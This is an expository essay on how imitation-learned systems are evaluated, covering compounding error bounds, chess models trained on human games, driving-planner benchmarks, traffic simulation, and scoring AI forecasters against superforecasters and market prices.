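Suppose a policy has a 1% chance of choosing wrongly at each step of a 100-step task, and never gets back on track after its first error. The chance that the first error comes at step *t* is 0.99^(t−1) × 0.01, and the policy then loses that step and all later ones, 101 − *t* in total. Multiplying these two numbers for each step and adding up the results gives an average loss of about 37 steps. A policy that recovered immediately from every error would lose an average of 100 × 0.01 = 1 step. Rajaraman, Yang and colleagues (2020) use a sum of this kind in *Toward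 the Fundamental Limits of Imitation Learning* to explain how errors compound.

| Steps in the task | Steps lost, no recovery | Steps lost, immediate recovery | Worst-case bound |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10 | 0.5 | 0.1 | 1 |
| 20 | 2.0 | 0.2 | 4 |
| 100 | 37 | 1 | 100 |
| 200 | 114 | 2 | 200 |

Doubling a short task from 10 to 20 steps almost quadruples the loss. The bound in the last column grows with the square of the task's length until it reaches the length itself. *Efficient Reductions for Imitation Learning* (Ross and Bagnell, 2010) introduced it:

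J(π) ≤ J(π*) + T²ε.

J is the expected total cost over T steps, with a cost between 0 and 1 at each step, and π* is the demonstrator's policy. The error rate ε is measured only in situations that the demonstrator encounters. With 100 steps and a 1% error rate, the bound on the policy's loss is 100, the maximum possible total cost, so it guarantees nothing. At 0.1%, the bound falls to 10, and the loss in the no-recovery example falls to 4.9.

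Assuming no recovery is pessimistic, since a driver who brakes slightly late can usually carry on. But the bound is tight, meaning that on some tasks the loss grows with the square of the task's length.

One remedy is to teach the policy how to recover. *A Reduction of Imitation Learning and Structured Prediction to No-Regret Online Learning* (Ross, Gordon and Bagnell, 2010) proposed a method called DAgger, short for dataset aggregation. Engineers train a policy on recordings of the demonstrator and let it act. The demonstrator then gives the right action for each situation the policy reached. The engineers add these answers to the data, train again and repeat.

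With enough rounds, the extra cost is at most about *u*Tε plus a constant, where T is the task's length, ε is the error rate in situations that the policies themselves reach, and *u* is the most that one wrong action can add to the total cost if the demonstrator takes over immediately afterwards. When mistakes are easy to repair, *u* is small and the extra cost grows only in proportion to T. But *u* can be as large as T if one mistake can ruin the whole task, and the quadratic growth then returns. DAgger beat earlier methods at steering in a racing game and at playing Super Mario Bros., but it needs a demonstrator who can keep saying what to do in new situations.

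### When the length of the task stops mattering

Foster and colleagues showed that plain behaviour cloning can do much better than the quadratic bound suggests. Suppose the demonstrator always takes the same action in the same situation. If the engineers minimise log loss over *n* recordings of the whole task, then with probability at least 1 − δ

J(π*) − J(π) ≤ 8R log(2|Π|/δ) / n.

J now stands for expected reward, R is the largest total reward available in one attempt, and |Π| is the number of policies training can choose from. The number of steps does not appear in the formula. With a million candidate policies and δ = 0.05, about 1,400 recordings guarantee a loss of at most 10% of R, whether the task has 100 steps or 10,000. If each step can earn a reward of up to 1, then R equals the number of steps, and the loss grows in proportion to that number rather than to its square.

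The proof uses the chance that the copier departs from the demonstrator at least once during an attempt. Both follow the same path until they first disagree, so this chance is the same whichever of them is acting. If it is 5%, the copier loses at most 5% of R on average, even if it never recovers. This is consistent with the earlier table, where the error rate at each step stays fixed as the task gets longer. Foster and colleagues instead fix the number of recordings, and longer recordings contain more data.

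The result assumes that the set of candidate policies includes the demonstrator's own, or one close to it. The set must also not grow more complex as the task gets longer, which is reasonable if the same network acts at every step. If each step has its own rule, the quadratic growth returns. Rajaraman and colleagues proved that no method can then avoid it in the worst case, even one that questions the demonstrator throughout.

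Human data fit these assumptions poorly. People vary their actions, so the upper bound on the loss shrinks as 1/√*n* instead of 1/*n*. If every step carries a reward, the number of recordings needed can again grow with the square of the length. People also know things that recordings leave out, as in the game with the prize and the frog, and no policy based only on the recorded situation can then match theirs.

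Foster and colleagues tested their theory on a simulated walking robot and an Atari game, using another AI policy as the demonstrator. The gap between the copier's performance and the demonstrator's did not grow with the length of the task. Length also made little difference in simplified experiments on generating text, though those results were less clear.

### Actions on a continuous scale

This guarantee requires the copier to choose exactly the demonstrator's action most of the time. That is possible for words or chess moves, but a steering angle can take any value. A policy that turns the wheel by 10.01 degrees when the driver chose 10 has made an error, and it will make one at nearly every step. Its performance therefore depends on whether these tiny errors grow.

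Small errors in copying a demonstrator can become large when the copier acts. *The Pitfalls of Imitation Learning when Actions are Continuous* (Simchowitz, Pfrommer and Jadbabaie, 2025) proves that this can happen even in systems where disturbances die away by themselves. The result covers every copier whose actions are a smooth, non-random function of the situation. On some tasks, the error of any such copier when acting exceeds the best achievable error on the demonstrator's data by a factor that grows exponentially with the number of steps. For example, if a deviation grows by 10% per step, one centimetre becomes 1.17 metres after 50 steps and 138 metres after 100.

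The proof uses two systems, each with its own demonstrator, whose recordings are indistinguishable. The corrections that stabilise one system make the other unstable. Doing nothing would be safe in both but would not copy either demonstrator. A smooth policy that copies well must therefore destabilise one of the two. In a simulation of such a task, even random commands eventually produced smaller errors than every learned policy.

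Simchowitz and colleagues found that some popular robotics techniques help. With action chunking, the policy outputs several actions at a time, which are carried out before the next observation is used. Diffusion policies generate each action from random noise, so they are not restricted to one smooth response. Demonstrations that cover a wide range of situations can also make plain behaviour cloning work. *Action Chunking and Exploratory Data Collection Yield Exponential Improvements in Behavior Cloning* (2025), a follow-up, supports both chunking and more varied data. But if disturbances grow by themselves, as they do when balancing a pole, no method that learns only from recordings can avoid exponential growth in error in the worst case.

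These are worst cases, and a robot trained by copying can still work, as Foster and colleagues' walking robot did with continuous actions. But the theorem shows that a low error on human recordings does not guarantee good behaviour, even in a system that seems to tolerate small errors.

### Whether a copier can surpass its teachers

A model trained to copy people might also do better than the people it learned from. *Transcendence* (Zhang, Zhu and colleagues, 2024) tested this by training networks similar to language models on chess games from Lichess, a free chess website. Each network saw only games between players below a certain rating, a number that estimates playing strength. It learned to predict the text of the game record, without seeing a board, the rules or the players' ratings.

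Temperature controls how randomly a model chooses. At a temperature of 1, the model draws moves with the probabilities it learned, and near 0 it almost always picks the most probable move. At low temperature, the networks trained on games by players rated up to 1000 and up to 1300 both reached a rating of about 1500.

Low temperature was essential to the result. A network that perfectly matches the average of its teachers' probabilities, and draws its moves from them, earns the average of their scores. In the simple case where every teacher contributes equally in every position, this can't exceed the best teacher's score. Picking the most probable move works more like a vote. Two invented positions show when the vote helps:

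| | Players' moves | Good moves at temperature 1 | Good moves near temperature 0 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Scattered errors | 40% play the good move; 10% play each of six different bad moves | 40% | 100% |
| A shared error | 40% play the good move; 60% take a pawn and fall into a trap | 40% | 0% |

The players are equally good in both positions. In the first, their mistakes differ, so the good move gets the most votes. In the second, most of them fall for the same trap, and the low-temperature copier makes that mistake every time, so it does worse than the average player it copied.

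The chess data fit this explanation. When Zhang and colleagues lowered the temperature of the 1000 network, its estimated chance of winning rose by an average of 2.15 percentage points per move, with much larger gains in a few positions. This would be expected if voting mainly removes occasional blunders. The network trained on games capped at 1500 did not surpass the players it learned from. Those players' moves were also less varied, although the researchers could measure this only in common positions, mostly near the start or end of a game. They suggest that a 1000-rated player resembles a 1500-rated player who makes random mistakes, but a 1500-rated player does not resemble a 2000-rated one in the same way.

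The gain is probably real, but it doesn't show that the networks discovered better chess. They earned their ratings against Stockfish, a chess engine, rather than people. Zhang and colleagues say that removing errors is not evidence that a model can find solutions beyond human experts. Playing better also made the networks less human-like, because people vary their moves much more than a low-temperature network does.

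*A Taxonomy of Transcendence* (2025) describes two other ways a model that copies people can outperform them. If doctors write mostly about medicine and lawyers mostly about law, a model that copies both can do better across the two subjects than any single doctor or lawyer. A model may also learn to combine different people's knowledge to give answers that none of them gave. The paper tests these ideas in controlled settings and does not cover the discovery of entirely new skills.

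### Two ways to score a driver

One way to test self-driving software is to compare it with a human driver. The planner is the part of the software that decides where the car will go over the next few seconds. In an open-loop test, researchers give the planner a recorded situation and measure how far its plan is from the path the human driver took. In a closed-loop test, the planner drives in a simulator, and researchers score safety, progress and comfort.

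*Parting with Misconceptions about Learning-based Vehicle Motion Planning* (Dauner, Hallgarten and colleagues, 2023) compared planners in both ways on nuPlan, a benchmark built from 1,300 hours of real driving. All scores run from 0 to 100, and higher is better. In the closed-loop tests, the surrounding traffic either replayed the recording or reacted to the planner's car.

| Planner | Closeness to human path | Driving, replayed traffic | Driving, reactive traffic |
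|---|---|---|---|
| PDM-Open (learned) | 86 | 50 | 54 |
| GC-PGP (learned) | 83 | 59 | 55 |
| Urban Driver (learned) | 82 | 53 | 50 |
| PlanCNN (learned) | 64 | 73 | 72 |
| PDM-Closed (rules) | 42 | 93 | 92 |
| Intelligent Driver Model (rules) | 38 | 76 | 77 |
| PDM-Hybrid (rules plus learned correction) | 84 | 93 | 92 |
| Recorded human path | 100 | 94 | 80 |

Apart from the hybrid, the planners closest to the human path drove worst. The Intelligent Driver Model, a formula more than twenty years old for following the lane and keeping a safe distance, drove better than every purely learned planner. In one example it took a different lane from the human driver, which lowered its closeness score, but it stayed safely on the road. PDM-Open predicted the correct lane but drove off the road as its small errors built up.

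PDM-Open had the best closeness score of any planner, although its only inputs were its own motion and the centre line of its route. Since a planner with no information about other vehicles can score best, a high closeness score is weak evidence that a planner understands traffic.

The hybrid shows even more clearly that a planner's closeness score can rise without its driving getting better. PDM-Closed simulates 15 candidate plans and chooses the best by a set of rules. Dauner and colleagues made the hybrid by adding a learned correction that made the plans more human-like, but only beyond the first two seconds. The simulator's steering used only those first two seconds, so the car drove exactly as before while its closeness score doubled from 42 to 84. When they applied the correction to the whole plan, the closeness score rose to 87, but the driving score in reactive traffic fell from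 92 to 58.

The driving scores also have weaknesses. *Towards learning-based planning* (2024), the nuPlan team's paper, warns that the reactive traffic uses much the same formula as the Intelligent Driver Model and may favour it. That can't fully explain the model's lead over the learned planners, because it also beat them in replayed traffic, though it beat PlanCNN only narrowly. PDM-Closed chooses plans by rules that closely resemble the benchmark's scoring, which probably raises its score. Its lead over the recorded human path in reactive traffic therefore doesn't show that it drives better than a person.

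### How researchers test planners now

Open-loop tests take few resources to run and are repeatable, so researchers still use them, but trust them less. The survey *Post-Training in End-to-End Autonomous Driving* (2026) recommends treating the scores only as supporting evidence. *Comfortably Stuck* (2026) names Bench2Drive as the default closed-loop test for end-to-end systems, which turn camera images directly into plans. Bench2Drive consists of 220 short routes in the CARLA simulator.

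NAVSIM, now one of the main benchmarks, is a compromise. It takes a four-second plan from a recorded moment and checks what would happen if the car followed it, without letting the surrounding traffic react. The first version's score is

NC × DAC × (5·TTC + 2·C + 5·EP) / 12,

where NC stands for avoiding collisions that are the car's fault, DAC for staying on drivable ground, TTC for keeping enough time before a possible collision, C for comfort and EP for progress. A plan that leaves the road scores 0 however closely it resembles a person's.

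Rules of this kind predict driving performance much better than distance from the human path does. *Do Open-Loop Metrics Predict Closed-Loop Driving?* (Wang, Jiang and colleagues, 2026) compared published scores with results on Bench2Drive. For distance, it reports a rank correlation of −0.36 across seven systems, too weak to distinguish from chance, though the figures it lists give about −0.14. For NAVSIM's score, the correlation was 0.90 across eight systems. One exception was SafeDrive, a very cautious system that ranked third on NAVSIM but fifth on Bench2Drive, which penalises cars for driving too slowly. With only eight systems, the 0.90 could change considerably as more results appear.

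Models that plan turns well on NAVSIM can still fail when they have to drive. *LaWanle* (Gao, Gao and colleagues, 2026) collected 269 turns at junctions from three simulators that recreate real roads. On NAVSIM's turns, 86–95% of the plans from four leading models succeeded. When the same models had to drive the 269 turns, they passed only 9–68%, depending on the model and simulator, even under a more lenient rule. The recorded human drives passed 88–100%.

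Compounding error is at least part of the cause. Inside junctions, one model's plans strayed more than a metre from the human path in 2–3% of frames at positions a human driver had reached, but in 12% at positions the model had reached by itself. NAVSIM can't measure this difference because it tests plans only at or near the human driver's positions. Rotating the car by only 4 degrees as it entered a junction made three models fail between a fifth and a third of the turns they had otherwise passed, although each model was affected by rotation in only one direction, which differed between models.

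Gao and colleagues then trained an open-source lane-keeping model to make turns. Training on recorded driving raised its pass rate in one simulator from 19% to 51%, and a further stage with DAgger raised it to 76%. Its pass rate also rose in the two simulators where it had not trained, from 11% to 56% and from 3% to 47%. Leaving out the examples from situations the model had reached by itself lowered the final pass rates by 9 to 15 points, so much of the improvement came from the rest of the training.

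Teaching recovery from artificial errors was less useful. Gao and colleagues pushed the car off course during training and showed it the way back. The resulting model recovered from 23 of 27 such pushes, compared with 14 for a version trained equally long without them, but it passed no more turns when driving normally. Results also depended on the simulator. Models passed an average of 64% of turns in the simulator on which their developers had trained them or reported their results, and 36% in the other two. A closed-loop score is therefore better evidence than closeness to a human path, but models need to be tested in more than one simulator.

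### Simulated drivers that should behave like people

Closed-loop tests need other road users, and these should behave like humans. Cars that replay a recording will not slow down for a planner that behaves differently from the original driver, so they seem more aggressive than real drivers. Cars that follow a simple formula give way too readily. A planner tested among either kind may get a misleading score.

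*The Waymo Open Sim Agents Challenge* (Montali, Lambert and colleagues, 2023) set up a public competition to simulate realistic traffic. Each entry receives about one second of a real scene and produces 32 versions of the next eight seconds, with up to 128 vehicles, cyclists and pedestrians. The evaluators use nine measures to compare these versions with what really happened, including speed, distance to the nearest object, collisions and leaving the road. For each measure, they build a histogram of the simulated values and find the probability it assigns to the real value. The realism score is a weighted average of these probabilities, with collisions and road departures counting double.

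In 2023, cars that kept a constant speed and direction scored 0.287, and the best entry scored 0.645. Thirty-two copies of the real recording scored 0.722, which Montali and colleagues treat as a practical ceiling. A model scored 11% higher when it produced 32 different futures than when it repeated its most likely one 32 times. Picking the most common action, which helped the chess networks, is therefore the wrong choice for simulating realistic traffic.

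Average distance from the recorded path also proved a poor guide to realism. The best entry's simulated road users were on average 3.9 metres from their real paths, compared with 2.1 metres for a lower-scoring entry. A driver who turned left at a junction might on another day have turned right, so a realistic simulation must sometimes differ from the recording. The nuPlan closeness score likewise compared a planner with what one driver did on one occasion, so a planner could score badly while driving as many other people would.

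A planner should avoid every collision it can, but simulated traffic should not be perfectly safe. Real drivers get distracted, and a bad planner should have accidents in simulation. Traffic can also be free of collisions and still be unrealistic, as it would be if every car stayed parked. Some entrants discarded simulated futures that contained collisions. Montali and colleagues warn that this could hide crashes caused by the planner and make it look safer than it is.

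Later work still aims for realism. *Advancing Multi-agent Traffic Simulation via R1-Style Reinforcement Fine-Tuning* (2025) uses reinforcement learning to tune simulated road users, and the 2025 leaderboard ranked entries by a realism score. *Bridging Local Observation and Global Simulation in Closed-Loop Traffic Modeling* (2026) adds checks on every moving road user in a scene. It compares the overall distribution of behaviour with real data and counts collisions, road departures and broken traffic rules.

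These scores are least informative about rare and dangerous behaviour, which safety tests most need to reproduce. The recordings behind the Waymo challenge contain few crashes or near misses, so an entry can score well while simulating them badly. Montali and colleagues suggest collecting more close calls from real driving or starting simulations from artificially difficult situations.

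## Scoring forecasts of real events

Researchers can score forecasts of real events without a simulator, whereas they can test a self-driving planner only as well as they can simulate traffic. They collect probabilities, wait, and compare them with what happened, so nobody's opinion decides the right answer. These tests still involve human forecasts, most importantly because many systems see a market price before they answer.

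### Why honest probabilities score best

Most forecasting tests use the Brier score. For a yes-or-no question, it is

(*f* − *o*)²,

where *f* is the forecast probability of "yes", and *o* is 1 if the answer turns out to be yes and 0 if it turns out to be no. Lower is better. A perfect forecast scores 0, a forecast of 50% always scores 0.25, and a fully confident wrong answer scores 1. Log loss has no upper limit, so under that measure one confident mistake can outweigh hundreds of good forecasts.

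Under a proper scoring rule, forecasters get their best expected score by reporting the probabilities they believe. The Brier score is strictly proper, as *On misconceptions about the Brier score in binary prediction models* (2025) notes, which means that every other report has a worse expected score. The rain example shows why. If it rains on 60% of days, the expected Brier score of a forecast *f* is

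0.6(1 − *f*)² + 0.4*f*² = (*f* − 0.6)² + 0.24.

The 0.24 comes from the weather, and no forecast based on the sky alone can reduce it. The other term is the squared distance between the forecast and 0.6, so it is zero only when the forecast is 0.6. Some reasonable-looking rules, including absolute error, |*f* − *o*|, do not give a forecast of 0.6 the best expected score.

| Forecast | Expected Brier score | Expected absolute error |
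|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | 0.25 | 0.50 |
| 0.6 | 0.24 | 0.48 |
| 0.8 | 0.28 | 0.44 |
| 1.0 | 0.40 | 0.40 |

Under absolute error, a forecaster who believes that the chance of rain is 60% does best by claiming that rain is certain.

The table also shows that a bad forecast worsens the average score only slightly. System A, which forecasts a 0.8 chance of rain, has an expected Brier score 0.04 worse than system B, which forecasts 0.6. Luck matters far more on any single day, since A scores 0.12 better than B if it rains and 0.28 worse if it doesn't. The expected gap takes about 100 days to reach twice its standard error, the usual margin for ruling out chance. Forecasting tests therefore need many questions, and even then they may not distinguish two good forecasters.

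### Calibration

Calibration is the agreement between stated probabilities and observed frequencies. For example, events that a calibrated forecaster gives a 95% chance happen 95% of the time. System A is not calibrated, because it forecasts an 80% chance of rain but rain falls on 60% of days.

*Mirror, Mirror on the Wall* describes a related check, which compares a forecaster's actual score with the score they expect. Forecasters who believe their own probabilities expect to be calibrated, so anyone can calculate their expected score from those probabilities. A forecaster who believes their forecast of 0.8 expects an average Brier score of 0.8 × 0.04 + 0.2 × 0.64 = 0.16. System A gets 0.28, so something is wrong with its forecasts.

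A calibrated forecaster can still be fairly uninformative. System B forecasts a 60% chance of rain every day and is perfectly calibrated. Suppose a third system uses barometer readings as well, and forecasts 90% on four days out of seven and 20% on the other three. If it rains on 90% of the first group of days and 20% of the second, this system is also calibrated, and its forecasts average 60%. Its expected Brier score is 0.12, half of system B's 0.24, because its forecasts distinguish days when rain is likely from days when it is unlikely. The Brier score measures both calibration and this ability to distinguish days, which is one reason to prefer it to a check of calibration alone.

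### Keeping the answers out of the test

A language model's training text may contain the answer to a question about the past. "Will a nuclear weapon be detonated in 2023?" tests forecasting only if that text ends before the answer was known. Karger, Chen and colleagues (2024) explain in *ForecastBench* that researchers can't rely on this, because developers' stated cut-off dates are often estimates and later rounds of training can add newer facts. They add that developers have a financial interest in high scores, and that any fixed set of questions goes out of date once new models are trained on text that includes the answers.

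Searching the web is another source of leaked answers, since a page that seems to date from before an event may have changed after it. Several papers have reported that AI systems beat top forecasters on questions that had already resolved. In *AI forecasting in 2026 what 11 analyses say*, Metaculus, which runs a forecasting website, says it doesn't accept these results as conclusive, partly because many of the papers report problems with leaked information.

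Karger and colleagues avoid the problem by using only questions that have no answer yet, such as who will win a future election, so training data can't contain the answers. But a question about an event a year away takes a year to score. A system can still find out what other forecasters think, and this matters a great deal.

### How ForecastBench works

ForecastBench is a continuing test run by the Forecasting Research Institute, which issues a new set of yes-or-no questions every two weeks, now 500 per round. Half are dataset questions, which software generates from public databases. A typical one is whether riots in the Philippines over a certain 30 days will exceed their recent average. For each dataset question, forecasters give separate probabilities for up to eight dates, from a week to ten years ahead.

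The other half are market questions, taken from Manifold, Metaculus, Polymarket and the RAND Forecasting Initiative. On these sites people bet on events or submit probabilities, and the site combines their views into one number. If a contract that pays $1 when an event happens costs 36 cents, that price implies a 36% chance of the event. One market question was whether a human would set foot on Mars by 2030.

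Karger and colleagues recruited 500 members of the public and 39 superforecasters, people with excellent records in earlier forecasting tournaments, as a human baseline. They took each group's median forecast on each of 200 questions. In 2024 the superforecasters had a Brier score of 0.096 and the public 0.121. The best language model scored 0.122 when given the market price, and the best model without the price scored 0.136.

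In the original design, a market question that had not yet resolved received a provisional score, the squared distance between the system's forecast and the crowd's latest forecast. Karger and colleagues reasoned that crowds approach the truth as the deadline nears. This is sensible as a stopgap, but until a question resolved, a system did best by predicting the crowd's forecast, even if it had good evidence that the crowd was wrong.

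The superforecasters answered their questions once, in July 2024, and newer models have answered different ones. The organisers therefore adjust scores for question difficulty, using a method described in *How well can large language models predict the future?* (Bastani, Kučinskas and Karger, 2025). For dataset questions, a statistical model estimates each forecaster's skill and each question's difficulty together. GPT-4.5 shares no questions with the superforecasters, but both share questions with other models, so they can be compared through those models. For market questions, the organisers use the Brier score of the market price as the difficulty and subtract it from the forecaster's score. On the 57 of their market questions that had resolved by August 2026, the superforecasters averaged 0.0830 and the market 0.1003. Their adjusted score is therefore −0.0173, which means they beat the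 market because lower Brier scores are better.

The organisers then add back the market's average Brier score across all questions and convert the total to a scale on which higher is better. *Making Forecasting Scores Easier to Interpret* (Kučinskas, Bastani and Reynolds, 2026) introduced this scale, the Brier Index:

Brier Index = (1 − √Brier score) × 100.

Always answering 50% gives an Index of 50, and perfect foresight gives 100. An Index of 70 does not mean that 70% of the answers were right. A forecaster who says 51% for everything that happens and 49% for everything that doesn't is on the correct side of 50% every time, but has an Index of only 51.

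Kučinskas and colleagues at first wrote that the Index was strictly proper, then corrected this after readers objected. With a single question, the Index is 100 × (1 − |*f* − *o*|), so the best report is 0 or 1, as with absolute error in the table above. The problem nearly disappears with many independent questions, because the organisers average the Brier scores before taking the square root. They calculate that ten questions are enough to bring the best report very close to the honest one.

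Market scores on the Index can be compared only with others from the same date. The superforecasters' score fell from 80.3 in April 2026 to 75.6 in August, although their forecasts had not changed. The market had done worse on newly resolved questions, which raised the average that the organisers add back.

### AI systems and the best human forecasters

In October 2025, Bastani and colleagues projected that language models would match superforecasters on ForecastBench in November 2026. A new projection in March 2026, using the Brier Index, moved the date to May 2027. The Forecasting Research Institute's *AI models have likely reached parity with superforecasters on ForecastBench*, published in July 2026, reported that several systems were statistically indistinguishable from the superforecasters, including entries from Cassi AI, xAI and Google DeepMind. Cassi's system searches for recent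 information, combines forecasts from several models and has another model review their reasoning. It was also the first AI system to rank above the superforecasters on market questions.

"Indistinguishable" here means that the Institute found no statistically significant difference between a system and the superforecasters, which doesn't prove that they are equally accurate. The Institute calculated how likely a gap as large as the observed one would be if they were. The probability was 0.41 for Cassi, about 0.15 for xAI's two entries and 0.14 for Google DeepMind's, and researchers usually require less than 0.05 before they call a difference real. The humans' market score also depends on only 57 questions, and in the rain example, 57 days would not be enough to tell system A from system B.

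The Institute cautions that its comparison with the 2024 human forecasts is an extrapolation that becomes less reliable over time, and that the scores may shift as more questions resolve. It considers the results more consistent with equal accuracy than with an AI lead. Seventeen AI entries also ranked above the superforecasters on a preliminary leaderboard, but that leaderboard covers only dataset questions, and early rankings can be temporary. Three of the four Google DeepMind models that ranked above the superforecasters there in March had fallen below them by April.

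Good Judgment, a company that sells superforecasters' predictions to governments and businesses, objects to the human baseline. Its *Not So Fast* argues that the Institute compared steadily improving AI systems with a single set of human forecasts from 2024, which people made largely alone and with little chance to update. Earlier research found that teams of forecasters beat individuals. The company has a commercial interest in the answer, but it is clearly right that the human forecasts are old, as the Institute concedes. It is only partly right that people worked alone. Roughly halfway through their nine days, the superforecasters could see and discuss one another's forecasts, though each question drew only about eight forecasters on average, and Good Judgment says it normally uses at least 16.

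The company also reports that language models have not matched superforecasters in its client work, but it describes the sample as small and gives no figures. A new round with superforecasters would be better evidence. The Institute planned one for autumn 2026 but had published no result by early December.

Other contests do use current human forecasts. The Metaculus Cup is a seasonal tournament in which hundreds of entrants forecast things like oil prices or the spread of an outbreak. On 5 September 2026 an AI system won it for the first time, and others came second and fifth, the Hindustan Times reported. Humans came third and fourth. *Tetlock Among the Machines* (Telling the Future, 2026), by a forecaster who works with the company Preseen, reports that a Preseen AI system came third in the spring Cup. One man in Texas, Jeffrey Liang, built the September winner in under 150 hours for a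 couple of thousand dollars, and it beat entries from several well-funded companies.

The Cup is a weaker comparison than its headline suggests, because the best human forecasters don't necessarily enter. It also gives points to those whose forecasts are closest for longest, which probably helps a bot that can update every question as soon as news arrives. Telling the Future compares such successes to exhibition results and says they don't prove that AI has equalled people.

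Metaculus runs a stricter test, FutureEval, in which bots and ten of its professional forecasters (the Pros) answer the same questions in the same season. It compares the Pros' median forecast with that of the ten best bots, which it chooses by their results on other questions. *FutureEval Summer 2026 Results* (Wilson, 2026) gives the history of this comparison. A score of zero means the two teams did equally well, and a negative score means the Pros did better.

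| Season | Bot team's score against the Pros | Statistically significant Pro win? |
|---|---|---|
| Q3 2024 | −11.3 | Yes |
| Q4 2024 | −8.9 | No |
| Q1 2025 | −17.7 | Yes |
| Q2 2025 | −20.03 | Yes |
| Spring 2026 | −1.25 | No |
| Summer 2026 | −0.26 | No |

Metaculus's Pros led the bots "by a large margin" in mid-2025 but not in 2026, although Good Judgment cited Metaculus for that claim in July. Individual Pros still do well. Nine of the ten beat every bot in spring, and four did in summer. FutureEval has few questions (99 in the spring comparison), but it avoids the old baseline that weakens ForecastBench, and its results are much the same. The best AI systems now forecast about as well as very good human forecasters on questions that resolve within months.

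### The copied market price

In ForecastBench's main tournament, the prompt for each market question includes the market price from ten days before the forecast is due. That price is a human forecast, so a system can do well by repeating what people think, much as a system in the rain example could repeat the townspeople's forecast.

Some systems do almost exactly this. Bastani and colleagues found that GPT-4.5's forecasts correlated at 0.994 with the prices it had been shown, and matched the price exactly on 26 of 122 questions. At the time, it was the best language model on market questions, ahead of several newer ones, but they concluded that its score was little evidence of its own ability.

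Dominus (2026), in *The Copier Line*, worked out what a pure copier would score. The shown price is older than the price on the due date, so it is slightly less accurate. Its average Brier score is about 0.0845, compared with 0.0769 for the later price. Putting 0.0845 into the formula gives (1 − √0.0845) × 100, or 70.93. The figures for August 2026 are:

| Forecaster | Brier Index on market questions |
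|---|---|
| ForecastBench's baseline models, without the price | 51.5 |
| The same models, with the price | 68.1 |
| Copying the shown price | 70.93 |
| Copying the price on the due date | 72.26 |
| Superforecasters' median | 75.6 |
| Cassi's best system | 76.6 |

The baseline models are ordinary language models that the organisers run without search tools. Without the market price, they barely beat the score of 50 earned by always answering 50%. Giving them the price raised their typical score by about 16 points, but they would have scored even higher by copying it. Most of their improvement over 50 on these questions therefore came from human forecasts. The result may not apply to systems that can search for news, because nobody has run the same paired test on them.

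Dominus also compared each of the 527 entries that had at least 50 resolved market questions with the market price. After correcting for multiple tests, 442 were significantly worse than the price and none was significantly better. Dominus describes this as losing to the price that forecasters were shown, but the calculation uses the official adjusted score, which compares forecasts with a later price. An entry that exactly copied the shown price would be about 0.0076 behind on that measure, so some of the 442 may have matched or beaten the price in their prompts. Measured against the score for copying the shown price, 70.93, a similar but smaller share of entries failed to do better: 204 of the 273 on the public leaderboard.

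Only Cassi's system and the superforecasters clearly beat the market before the correction, with p-values of 0.004 and 0.017. Dominus argues that these two need no correction because other people had singled them out weeks earlier. The argument is convincing for the superforecasters, whom the organisers chose as the reference group at the start, but less so for Cassi's system, which drew attention because it already topped the same leaderboard. The system's lead over the market is probably real but may be smaller than it looks.

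The human forecasters also had the market price, so the comparison between people and machines is fair in this respect. One superforecaster wrote, "I think the current market price of 36% is about right." Using the price is also reasonable, because it is good evidence. But it makes the score hard to interpret, because a system with an Index of 70 is an accurate forecaster by any ordinary standard, yet its forecasts add no information to the market price.

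Hiding the price is only a partial remedy. Metaculus hides the Pros' forecasts from the bots to prevent copying, but a system that can search the web may still find a market's price. Good Judgment describes a *Financial Times* test in which an AI system forecast the US central bank's interest-rate decisions. The system only matched the market, and it wrote in its reasoning that it had relied heavily on market-based trackers. Dominus's proposal seems more practical. The organisers would print the copier's score on the leaderboard so that readers could see how much each forecaster adds to it.

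### What forecasting tests leave out

A forecast can be scored only if its question has a clear answer. For *The AI Superforecasters Are Here*, a July 2026 post on Astral Codex Ten, Scott Alexander asked an AI forecaster whether the rate of common colds would halve by 2040. It gave a 7% chance, partly because the United States doesn't routinely count colds, so even a real decline might be impossible to show. Benchmarks leave out questions like this, though people may care about them more than about the number of riots next month. ForecastBench also has only yes-or-no questions so far. Good Judgment's *What ForecastBench Doesn’t Measure (Yet)* adds that the company's clients often need forecasts across a full range of outcomes, or help in working out what to ask.

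Long-range forecasts are nearly untested. ForecastBench includes questions that resolve in ten years, but it began in 2024, so the resolved ones are mostly short-term. The Metaculus Cup covers about four months. Models that forecast well over short periods may not do so over long ones, and there is some evidence from games that they don't. In *ForecastBench-Sim*, Lee, Merrill and Karger (2026) gave language models a report on a game of Freeciv, a strategy game in which civilisations compete, and asked what would happen later. Nine models, including GPT-5.1, had an average Brier score of 0.205 when forecasting 30 turns ahead and 0.264 when forecasting 210 turns ahead. Always answering 50% would have scored 0.25, which is better than 0.264, so the models were too confident about the distant future. In a related analysis that Lee and colleagues cite, the model estimated a level that each civilisation's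 treasury had only a 10% chance of ending below, and about half of the treasuries ended below it.

Forecasts are also hard to score when the events share a common cause. In summer 2026, according to Astral Codex Ten, leading forecasters gave AI only a 5% chance of solving one of the Millennium Problems, a famous set of mathematical problems, that year, and it then solved one. One such miss is compatible with good calibration, since 5% events should happen 5% of the time. But human and AI forecasters have underestimated AI progress year after year. According to the blog, some experts regard these misses as a single large error, because AI abilities rise together, while others think the usual method of starting from historical frequencies works badly in this field. A hundred questions that depend on the same trend provide much less evidence than a hundred independent ones, so an ordinary calibration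 check can't easily settle who is right.

People making decisions often want conditional forecasts, such as how likely a recession is if a certain party wins an election. If the party loses, the forecast can't be scored. Astral Codex Ten reports that when the Forecasting Research Institute tested AI systems about a year ago, they did significantly worse on conditional questions than on ordinary ones. The Institute is preparing a new test.

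Even a perfect conditional forecast may not show what causes what. Suppose the economy will be bad next year with probability 0.5. The opposition wins the election with probability 0.9 if the economy is bad and 0.3 if it is good. Whoever wins, the economy is bad the year after that with probability 0.8 if it was bad the year before and 0.2 if it was good.

| | Chance of a bad economy afterwards |
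|---|---|
| If we learn that the opposition won | 65% |
| If we learn that the opposition lost | 27.5% |
| If someone could simply set the result, either way | 50% |

The conditional forecasts are correct, but they would badly mislead a voter who read them as advice, because the election result here is only a sign of how the economy was already doing and has no effect on it. The same distinction, between seeing an action and performing it, caused trouble in the game with the prize and the frog.

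One possible remedy is to ask for many conditional forecasts at once. In the example, the winner makes no difference once we hold the earlier state of the economy fixed, so the misleading gap disappears. Forecasting hundreds of such combinations would be impractical for people but takes an AI system little effort. At least one company tries something like this, but nobody has published a study of how well it works. The method can fail if the forecaster leaves out a variable that matters.

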